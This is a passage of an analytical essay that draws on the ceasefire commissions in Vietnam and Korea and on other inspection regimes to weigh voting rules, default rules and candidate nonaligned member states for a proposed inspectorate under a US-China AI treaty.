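The truce gave both armies 300 days to withdraw, the French and their Vietnamese allies to the south and the communist-led Viet Minh to the north. Both did so, and the Government of Canada counts the withdrawal among the commission's successes. The commission probably deserves only part of the credit. Schreiber quotes the historian Robert Randle, who found that the armies often withdrew without adequate supervision, because their commanders had decided to comply before the inspectors were in place.

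Civilians were a harder test, because the North did not want to lose them. During the same 300 days, anyone could move to the other zone, and the local authorities had to help. *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (Słowiak, 2019), which draws on Polish foreign ministry archives, gives the commission's count as 892,876 people going south and 4,269 going north. Many northern officials refused travel permits or hid that people could apply for them. In early October 1954, nearly 10,000 people who hoped to leave had gathered at Phat Diem, where the local priests were encouraging emigration. After a mobile team intervened, the authorities took 8,268 people by motor boat to the French evacuation zone. The team could not force them to do this, but both Vietnamese governments still wanted to avoid bad publicity.

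Another team toured Phat Diem and the surrounding villages from 27 November to 3 December. A crowd blocked its way on the first day. Over the following days, 65 families with 439 members told the team that they wanted to go south, as did 72 nuns. The team reported that officials were cooperative and that it met few obstacles, but the Canadian member gave a very different account in comments attached to the report. He had watched officials walk ahead of the team and turn people back. One woman ignored them and waded chest-deep across a canal to reach the inspectors. Armed guards pushed a nun back into a building when she tried to approach. He added that such incidents were usually over before he could point them out to the Indian chairman.

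Because the rules allowed separate conclusions, his account went into the record, but it had little effect on the outcome. Polish delegates persuaded India to blame local officials instead of the government in Hanoi, and the final report only mildly urged the North to do better.

Delay could be as useful to the North as a veto. The French asked for a team at the town of Ba Lang before any trouble started. The North's liaison officer held up the team's departure until 3 January 1955, and armed guards then kept it in the provincial capital, about 40 kilometres from the town, until 8 January. By then northern troops had crushed a revolt in Ba Lang and arrested more than 200 people. The Polish delegation also used delay at headquarters. When the French asked the commission to protect 4,000 of their former irregular soldiers, the Poles repeatedly raised doubts about the facts and the relevant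 articles. According to a Polish report that Słowiak quotes, this gave "our friends the chance to actually solve the problem", which meant destroying the unit.

A majority can overrule objections only after hearing them, which takes time. The target of an AI inspection might be able to pause or move a training run within hours, so a time limit on debate could matter as much as the number of votes required.

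India's caution made delay easier. Its chairmen usually intervened only when they had seen an undeniable violation themselves. Sherwood Lett, who led the Canadian delegation, told Ottawa that the Indian attitude concerned him more than the Polish moves, which he could predict. Warsaw had instructed its delegates not to antagonise the Indians. Because India held the swing vote on the commission, both camps spent much of their effort on its government.

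The North also restricted the teams' movements. It demanded 48 hours' notice of inspections and insisted that a northern guide accompany every team, so no visit could take place if the guide failed to appear. By 21 December 1954 the area where the teams could move freely had shrunk to a strip ten kilometres wide. The North had some legal basis for this, since the truce confined mobile teams to the borders, the coast and the demarcation line unless the host agreed to wider access. Canada opposed the restrictions, Poland supported them, and India looked for a compromise.

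### The reports of 1962 and 1965

By 1962 the North was sending fighters and weapons to insurgents in the South, and the United States had sent South Vietnam far more military personnel than the truce allowed. In a special report of 2 June, India and Canada found that both sides had broken the agreement. The North had sent men and arms to support attacks in the South, they found, while South Vietnam had accepted forbidden American military aid, and the new American command there amounted to a military alliance, which the truce prohibited. Poland wrote a dissent, and India wrote a rebuttal. The State Department published all three documents in July.

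Canada had therefore signed a finding that embarrassed its closest ally, though it had earlier been much more protective of Washington. Schreiber describes how Canadian delegates had argued that the Americans were merely replacing the departed French, which would have let them bring in up to 150,000 troops. Given that history, Canada's signature on the 1962 report was unusually good evidence that the American build-up broke the truce.

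Three years later India sided with Poland in a report of 13 February 1965 that criticised the American bombing of North Vietnam. Canada dissented and blamed the North's aggression. Another special report, on 27 February, covered the withdrawal of the commission's teams from the North. India's relations with both camps had changed since 1962, but for a test of the voting rule it matters more that India had now voted against each camp.

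Vote totals over the commission's whole life are hard to interpret. Thakur (1980), in *Peacekeeping and foreign policy*, tabulated the decisions in the commission's eleven interim reports and three special reports. He warns that delegates may have behaved differently in private, and that one decision can stand for many complaints if a party refused to let the commission investigate any of them. Brosnan's 1975 thesis, *The International Control Commission for Vietnam*, finds that India sided with Poland more often than with Canada, but sided with Canada on important decisions that affected South Vietnam's ability to maintain its security. A simple total would make India look friendlier to the North than it was on those decisions.

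The 1962 findings went to Britain and the Soviet Union, which had co-chaired the Geneva Conference. Britain proposed that the co-chairs invite both sides to cooperate with the commission again, and that the commission consider stationing mobile teams on Vietnam's borders (UK Parliament, 1962, record for 29 June). On 18 July, a British minister told the House of Commons that the Soviet government had not responded to the call for cooperation (UK Parliament, 1962). South Vietnam had been refusing inspections since December 1961, and the number of American military personnel there rose from about 3,000 at the end of that year to about 11,000 a year later. The first report of 1965 had no more effect, since sustained American bombing of the North began on 2 March.

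India's vote ended the deadlock on the commission, but the findings then went to two co-chairmen from opposite camps, and either could block joint action by doing nothing. The nine-seat AI design has the same weakness, because it leaves the response to a joint committee of the two powers. A treaty could avoid this if a finding of cheating, like a refusal to hand over logs, automatically suspended the matching limit on the other side.

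The commission also had no one willing to accept its findings. South Vietnam had never accepted the truce, and France, which had signed it, had left. The commission was even less able to enforce the limits on arms, an effort the Government of Canada calls "a complete failure". Both Vietnamese governments kept inspectors away from ports and airfields when forbidden cargo arrived.

### Four members and unanimity, 1973

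When the United States and North Vietnam negotiated a new truce in Paris, they abandoned both the nonaligned chairman and the majority vote. Of the new commission's four members, Hungary and Poland were communist, and Clemson University describes Canada and Indonesia as anti-communist. Article 18 of the *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (CVCE, 1973) required them to act unanimously. If they disagreed, the commission would forward their different views to the parties, but these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". Even a view that three of the four members shared therefore had no official standing, whereas a minority report had been a recognised document in 1954.

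The warring parties also had joint military commissions, which had to decide unanimously. These commissions were to refer their disagreements to the international commission, where a single member could also block a decision.

The drafters guarded against some kinds of deadlock. If the parties could not agree on a new budget, the commission would keep spending at the old rate and the parties would keep paying. Liaison officers could accompany an investigation only if they did not delay it, a rule that prevented a delaying tactic the North had used in 1954. The drafters did not protect findings from deadlock, probably on purpose. Washington and Hanoi both wanted the United States out of Vietnam, so neither had much use for a commission that could find it at fault.

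Fighting continued despite the truce. In a message that Schreiber quotes, the Canadian delegation told Ottawa that 6,060 incidents had been reported between 28 January and 14 March, or about 130 a day. The Hungarian and Polish field officers had no authority from their superiors to investigate alleged violations, so the Canadians and Indonesians often investigated without them. The resulting reports did not count as the commission's, because the rules required every team to act as a single body with all four members. The members also had to agree unanimously on what counted as evidence.

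Canada had expected trouble, so it joined on the condition that it could leave if the commission proved ineffective, and at first committed to only two months. It also announced that it would publicise the proceedings as it saw fit, which became known as the "open mouth" policy. Its foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, proposed sending the commission's reports to the UN Secretary-General, who could pass them to the Security Council, but both sides refused.

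Canada spoke publicly in place of filing minority reports, which the rules no longer recognised. This let outsiders know what Canadian officers had seen, but they had only Canada's word for it. Schreiber thinks speaking publicly weakened Canada's position with both the Americans and the Vietnamese. North Vietnam detained two Canadian officers as spies, and another died when his helicopter was shot down. The last Canadians left in July 1973.

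Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025) are kinder to the commission in *Between Frustration and Success*, calling it a "partial success" because it helped Canada's American ally. It did supervise the exchange of prisoners, which both sides wanted, just as both armies had wanted to withdraw in 1954. But the commission was supposed to serve both sides, so usefulness to the United States is a strange way to judge it. By the same standard, Hanoi could have called it a success because it did nothing to stop the northern advance.

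The effects of membership and voting rule are easier to separate in a table.

| Members | If a majority can decide | If everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps | Contested charges end in a tie, as in Korea | Either camp blocks the finding, as in Vietnam in 1973 |
| Two camps and a nonaligned member | The nonaligned member decides, as in Vietnam in 1962 and 1965 | Any one member blocks the finding |

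To reach a contested finding, a commission needed both a majority rule and a member willing to side with either camp.

### Nine seats and three voting rules

The nine-seat AI design has three nonaligned members, so no single government holds India's position. The drafters would still have to choose how many votes a finding requires. Suppose the American-aligned bloc accuses China of hiding a training run. Its three members vote for the finding, and the three Chinese-aligned members vote against it. Each nonaligned member studies the evidence independently and votes for the finding with probability 0.7 if the charge is true and 0.2 if it is false. These probabilities are invented, and different ones would give different results.

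A simple majority is five of the nine votes, so the charge needs at least two of the three nonaligned members. If each backs it with probability p, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

With p = 0.7 this comes to 78 per cent. A two-thirds majority requires six votes, so all three nonaligned members must agree, and the chance falls to 0.7³, or 34 per cent. Unanimity is impossible as long as the accused has allies on the commission.

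| Rule | Votes needed | True charges that pass | False charges that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 78% | 10% |
| Two-thirds | 6 | 34% | 1% |
| Unanimity | 9 | 0% | 0% |

A finding against China is much stronger evidence under the two-thirds rule than under simple majority. It multiplies the odds that China is guilty by about 43 rather than about 7.5. But nearly two-thirds of true charges fail under the two-thirds rule, and China could cite each failure as if it were an acquittal.

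A body with three nonaligned members would judge charges more accurately than a body with one. Under a simple majority, a body with a single nonaligned seat, like the 1954 commission, would pass 70 per cent of true charges and 20 per cent of false ones. With three nonaligned seats, it would pass 78 per cent of true charges and 10 per cent of false ones.

This advantage depends on the members judging independently. Nonaligned governments talk to each other, and they may rely on the same trading partners. If the three always voted together, they would be no more accurate than one, and the two-thirds rule would pass 20 per cent of false charges instead of 1 per cent.

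Pressure on one member would also change the results greatly. If China could be sure of one nonaligned vote, a true charge would need both of the others. Its chance of passing by simple majority would fall from 78 to 49 per cent, and it could never pass under the two-thirds rule. If the United States controlled one of the three votes instead, a false charge's chance of passing by simple majority would rise from 10 to 36 per cent. The two-thirds rule therefore protects an accused state well, but it also lets that state block a true charge by winning over a single government.

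Abstentions matter too, as the IAEA board's votes on Iran showed. Suppose that each nonaligned member backs a true charge with probability 0.4, opposes it with probability 0.2 and otherwise abstains. A finding then passes 35 per cent of the time if it needs five votes, but 54 per cent of the time if it needs only more votes for than against. Drafters who want the body to reach findings should count only votes for and against, because a nervous government will often abstain when it would not openly support the accuser.

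The best rule also depends on what a finding does. If it only establishes facts, a simple majority with published dissents seems right, because a government that doubts the result can read the objections. If a finding automatically releases the other side from its limits, a false one could end the agreement, and requiring six votes would be safer. The 1954 drafters made a similar distinction when they required unanimity for the gravest violations. They went too far, because unanimity gave each camp a veto in those cases. The minority reports they allowed at least made the evidence known.

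### Default rules in Iran and North Korea

If all three nonaligned members of the nine-seat body abstained, the two blocs would tie 3–3, and the default rule would determine whether an inspection took place.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default rule to get around the veto in the UN Security Council. The Council had agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran, and Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring them back. So the negotiators arranged for the sanctions to return automatically 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution.

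Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions off received only four of the fifteen votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four a week later. The sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China called this legally void and refused to recognise it. The default rule had formally restored the sanctions despite their opposition, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions.

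The same deal had an eight-member commission that could rule on disputed requests to visit undeclared sites. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five seats, and Iran, Russia and China held the other three. Five votes were enough for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one even if they voted together. Iran accepted this rule while it was under heavy sanctions. China would be in a much stronger position in talks on AI and would probably refuse it.

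In the North Korean case, the default favoured the state under investigation. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Security Council on how North Korea was evading UN sanctions, but its mandate needed regular renewal. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel had been looking into North Korean arms shipments to Russia, which gave Russia a clear motive to end its work. The panel stopped work at the end of April, although the sanctions it monitored had no expiry date and stayed in force. Later that year the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a monitoring team without Russia or China. It could carry on much of the research, but Russia could dismiss its reports as the work of one camp.

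An AI inspectorate should therefore not need a vote to stay in existence. Its mandate could run until both powers agreed to end it, and its budget could continue at the old rate, as in 1973. The drawback is that such a body can outlive its usefulness. The 1954 commission did so by many years, perhaps partly because it could reduce its activities only by unanimous decision. Schreiber quotes a Canadian brigadier who served on it in 1966 and 1967 and described masses of paper crossing the table to virtually no effect.

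### An inspection that seven of nine must vote to stop

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, which only a three-quarters vote can stop. The voting rule has therefore never been tested in a dispute between great powers. Governments may have held back because they feared retaliation, or worried that an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused.

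In the nine-seat AI body, a three-quarters rule would require seven members to object before an inspection was blocked. If an accused Chinese-aligned bloc won over all three nonaligned members, it would have only six votes and would still need one from an American-aligned state. The rule would therefore be almost the same as the right to demand a visit without a vote, which the nine-seat design already includes.

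The rule's obvious drawback is that it also protects requests made only to harass. If each visit forced a developer to stop its computers for two days while inspectors copied the logs, fifteen visits would add a month to a 90-day training run. A developer with 100,000 chips, each earning $2 an hour, would also lose about $144 million. A country that had fallen behind might consider this an easy way to slow its rival, and each visit would give its friends another look at the rival's methods.

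Requiring fewer votes to stop a visit would filter out some of these requests. The results below assume that the nonaligned members judge requests as accurately as they judged charges in the earlier example.

| Objectors needed to stop a visit | Well-founded requests stopped | Baseless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 22% | 90% |
| 6 of 9 | 3% | 51% |
| 7 of 9 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring six objectors to stop a request looks like the best compromise, but the table is probably too optimistic because members have much less evidence to judge before a visit. If nonaligned members supported half of the well-founded requests and 40 per cent of the baseless ones, the six-vote rule would stop about 13 per cent of well-founded requests and 22 per cent of baseless ones, so it would separate the two little better than chance.

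It would be better to judge the request after the inspection, when everyone has seen what the inspectors found. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows something similar: its council can consider whether a government that abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost. Having to pay would hardly deter the United States or China, but losing inspections might, if each had a yearly quota. For instance, the accuser could lose two inspections from its quota whenever all three nonaligned members judged its request abusive. Those members should not judge a request abusive merely because the inspectors found nothing, or governments would stop making requests based on honest suspicion.

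The seven-objector rule would also not help inspectors who were refused entry to a data centre. In Vietnam, the North could block an inspection by not sending its guide. An AI treaty could give the host a fixed time to let the team in, perhaps six hours, and count any further delay as a violation without a vote.

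## Which states could hold the nonaligned seats today

The vote calculations for the nine-seat body assume that three nonaligned members are acceptable to both powers and judge the evidence for themselves. India came closest to this description when it became chair of the Indochina commissions in 1954, but within six years its votes in Vietnam had shifted away from the side it first favoured.

### Why India's votes changed

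According to Gadkar-Wilcox's *Laos, North Vietnam, and the Credibility of Nehru’s Leadership in Asia, 1954-1962*, American officials opposed a formal role for India at Geneva, apparently because they expected its influence to work against them. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, supported India as chairman. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, wanted the job because he hoped that Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia would become neutral neighbours friendly to India, and he treated the truces as a test of whether nonalignment could work. He kept India out of SEATO, the American-led alliance for South-East Asia, partly because joining would have hurt India's reputation as an impartial chairman.

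Nehru liked the northern leader, Ho Chi Minh, and had a low opinion of the government in Saigon, which rejected the truce. In July 1955 a crowd broke into the Saigon hotels where the commission's members were staying and destroyed their belongings. From 1954 to 1959 the commission favoured the North in 72 per cent of its decisions. Indian sympathy may explain part of that figure, but Saigon was also likely to break the truce more often because it had rejected it.

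India's votes had changed by early 1960. It agreed with Canada, over Polish dissent, that a southern decree setting up harsh military tribunals did not in itself violate the truce. The same majority let the United States double its military advisers in the South on the grounds that they were replacing French instructors. This was a generous reading, because the French had mostly stayed in military academies while the Americans worked all over the country.

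Historians disagree about the cause. One explanation is India's quarrel with China, which began when Nehru gave the Dalai Lama asylum in 1959 and led to a border war in 1962. Mieczyslaw Maneli, who headed the Polish delegation in 1963 and 1964, wrote that the Indians saw everything "through the prism of their hostility toward China". Gadkar-Wilcox instead blames the presence of North Vietnamese troops in Laos, a country whose neutrality mattered greatly to Nehru's reputation. His evidence includes a secret note of April 1961 by M. D. Shahane, an Indian adviser to the commission, who thought that India had gained "a more objective view of communist tactics" since 1959.

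The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because both troubles began in the same year. Shahane's remark fits either one, and Maneli had a motive to dismiss findings against Poland's friends as prejudice. But hostility to China cannot account for all of India's later votes. In February 1965 India sided with Poland over the American bombing of North Vietnam. China and the Soviet Union had fallen out by then, so India could vote with a Soviet ally without helping China. India also had reasons to stay on good terms with both superpowers. It took American food aid and Soviet industrial aid, had received American weapons during its war with China, and was buying Soviet fighter aircraft.

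India eventually lost the confidence of governments on both sides. *Peacekeeping and foreign policy* reports that Zhou, who had backed India's chairmanship, spoke of the Indians with "anger, contempt, and disdain" when he met Maneli in 1963. In 1972 India angered South Vietnam by opening an embassy in Hanoi while keeping only a consulate in Saigon.

### Neutral states with a Western nomination

In Korea, the northern side could treat neutral Sweden and Switzerland as Western members however they behaved. The UN Command had chosen them, and their delegations lived on its side of the demarcation line and relied on it for transport and supplies. A state that both rivals must approve, as in the nine-seat design, would not start with this problem, but the problem could still arise if one power paid for or housed its inspectors.

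Members of the Korean commission have also changed alignment. North Korea expelled the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995, after their communist governments fell. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Of the countries that served on the Korean commission or the first Indochina commissions, only Switzerland and India now belong to no military alliance.

### Two AI coalitions

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven founders, including Singapore, and 25 signatories by August 2026. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also belong. If all 25 signatories also signed a looser statement on AI opportunity, another 10 countries have signed only that statement.

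China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. It had 29 signatories on 16 July 2026 and 38 about a month later, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists the founders. The outlet is not an obvious authority on diplomacy, but its list matches the regional totals in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Oman, but not India, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the UAE.

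Kazakhstan is the only one of WAICO's 29 founders to have also joined Pax Silica, though some of the nine later members may have done so too. Its AI minister said that WAICO would give countries a chance to help guide global AI governance, according to El Financiero's *La ‘guerra fría’ de la IA* (2026). Washington may not tolerate such double membership for long. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it as of August.

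Around 130 of the UN's 193 members belong to neither coalition, counting only states that signed for themselves as coalition members. But few of these 130 have many engineers who can inspect a data centre.

Membership in WAICO is also a crude measure of loyalty to China, since a country like Brazil can belong and still disagree with China about a training run. The organisation's treaty is nine pages long and stresses helping poorer countries with their AI infrastructure, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). China became the first member to ratify it only in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China presents the organisation as open to everyone, and its ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico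 ahead of APEC summit*).

Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding either, but some of its members have since gone further. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, among them India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, signed a declaration on jointly protecting sensitive technologies. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), stresses cooperation in enforcing each signatory's rules against "undue access, influence, or control". It does not name China, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded by criticising "exclusive groupings", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026).

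Beijing could fairly object to any of these four as a nonaligned member. An Indian or Singaporean inspector at a Chinese data centre would come from a government that has agreed to help keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors", which Beijing could reasonably take to mean China.

### The candidates

No common measure exists for the last column of the table, so its entries are rough judgements. The column on chips and cloud services is less uncertain, because nearly every country outside China trains its models on American-designed chips.

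| State | Military ties | Chips and cloud services | Coalition | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No alliance; security partner of the US, Japan and Australia; border dispute with China | American chips, mostly American cloud | Pax Silica | Very large software workforce, few developers of large models |
| Singapore | No treaty alliance with the US, but hosts its ships and aircraft | American chips, American and Chinese cloud | Pax Silica (founder) | Strong for its size, with a state institute for AI safety |
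| Switzerland | None; permanently neutral | American chips, mostly American cloud, and a national supercomputer | Neither | Strong; its universities have trained an open model |
| Brazil | Party to a defence treaty of the Americas that includes the US | American chips, mostly American cloud | WAICO | Moderate in AI; long experience of joint nuclear inspections with Argentina |
| Indonesia | None | American chips, American and Chinese cloud | WAICO | Limited |
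| UAE and Qatar | Both host American forces | American chips under licence, mostly American cloud | Pax Silica | UAE develops its own Falcon models; both rely heavily on foreign staff |
| Saudi Arabia | Defence agreements with the US and Pakistan | American chips under licence, American and Chinese cloud | Not a founder of either | Growing, but reliant on foreign staff |
| Kazakhstan | Member of a Russian-led alliance | American chips in its state supercomputer | Both | Limited in AI; hosts nuclear-test monitoring stations |

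Switzerland is the only state with strong expertise that belongs to no alliance and to neither coalition. The United States and China also find it convenient, and they held tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025. But Switzerland has adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia, and Moscow no longer regards it as neutral. Beijing might take the same view if Switzerland joined Western measures against China.

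The United States has also had doubts about Switzerland. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that left Switzerland off a list of 18 allies that could buy advanced chips freely. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the episode shows how much a neutral state's AI research depends on American permission.

The Gulf states have plenty of money and electricity for the work, and the UAE has invested heavily in data centres and cloud infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. But the UAE has also joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative. A UAE minister said that membership gave the country access to technology that many others lack, "in a very structured way", and faster approval of investments in the United States (The National's *UAE joins US-led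 Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026)). With those benefits at stake, its government would find it hard to reject an American accusation against China. Saudi Arabia was in early talks about joining Pax Silica in January 2026, so it may not stay outside both coalitions. Oman has joined China's organisation instead, but it lets American forces use its bases.

If the two powers could not find three states as neutral as Switzerland, they might accept Singapore, Indonesia and Switzerland together, since Singapore leans towards the American coalition, Indonesia leans towards the Chinese one, and Switzerland belongs to neither. Pairing states that lean in opposite directions makes the list easier to negotiate. In the worst case, however, Singapore would support every American charge and Indonesia would oppose it, leaving Switzerland as the only nonaligned vote. Switzerland would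 then decide alone under a simple majority, and under a two-thirds rule no contested charge against China would pass.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN avoided the question of alignment when it chose an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts, and the General Assembly appointed them to serve as individuals. No country could have more than two members. The members come from all five UN regional groups, after a search that covered 140 countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

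Regional balance is easier to agree on than bloc balance because nobody has to declare which side a country is on. But it guarantees much less: the Asia-Pacific group includes both China and Japan, so filling its quota does not determine how members would divide over a Chinese laboratory.

The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. When the panel presented its first report in Geneva in July, at a meeting of all the UN's members, the United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States objected more to the UN's role than to particular experts, so choosing different people would probably not have satisfied it.

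The panel has an easier task than an inspectorate would, because it reviews research and never has to find that a government broke a promise. Its co-chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. For an AI inspectorate, the useful part of the panel's design may be the appointment of individuals. The two powers could approve a Brazilian engineer or a Kenyan computer scientist whom they both respected, even if they distrusted that person's government. But the expert would still have a family, a career and perhaps a research budget at home, and the government there could threaten all three under pressure from a great power.

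### Dependence on one power or on both

The panel's report gives some support to the view that no state is truly neutral on AI. Tanner and colleagues cite its estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Any state that wants to train large models needs something from one of them, usually the United States.

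Some states that depend on American chips also depend on China. Chinese developers publish many of the models that other countries adapt. The Next Web reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, against 418 million in 2026 for Google's comparable Gemma family. These counts overstate the number of users because they include automated and repeated downloads, but Chinese models are clearly widely used. Singapore's national AI programme has built a version of its regional language model on Qwen. China also buys a large share of the exports of Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states.

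Some people would argue that a state which needs both powers has good reason to be fair. A simple model shows when this is true. Let A be what the state would lose by displeasing Washington, C what it would lose by displeasing Beijing, and h the value it places on voting as the evidence suggests. On an American charge against China, a vote in favour costs C and a vote against costs A. The state will vote honestly on both true and false charges only if

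|A − C| ≤ h.

The difference between the two penalties matters more than their size. If h is 2, a state that would lose 10 by offending Washington and 9 by offending Beijing can vote honestly, but a state that would lose 5 and 1 cannot, even though it depends less on both powers. By this reasoning, Indonesia, which needs American chips and Chinese trade, might judge more fairly than Qatar, which relies on American forces for its defence.

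The model leaves out abstention, which seriously weakens the argument. If the first state would lose only 3 by abstaining, it does better to abstain than to take a side and lose 9 or 10, even counting the 2 it gains from honesty. Depending on both powers may therefore lead a state to abstain rather than judge fairly. Abstentions were common in the IAEA board's votes on Iran. A state that needed little from either power would have less reason to abstain, but such states rarely have the expertise for the job.

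A secret ballot would give the three nonaligned members a little protection. The two camps' votes would be easy to guess, so a five-to-four result in favor of the charge would show that two of the three had supported it, but not which two, and each could deny having done so. If all three voted the same way, however, the result would reveal how each had voted.

The treaty could also reduce the penalties. Washington could approve the nonaligned members' chip purchases in advance for their whole term, and Beijing could promise not to restrict their trade. These commitments would need to cover delays as well as refusals, since either power could find a pretext to stall. Fixed terms without reappointment would help too, because a government hoping for another term has to please both powers. A term of about five years would limit the damage if a member's loyalties shifted as India's did. Letting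 the powers withdraw their approval during a term would address such a shift sooner, but a power accused of a violation could use that right to remove a member just before the vote.
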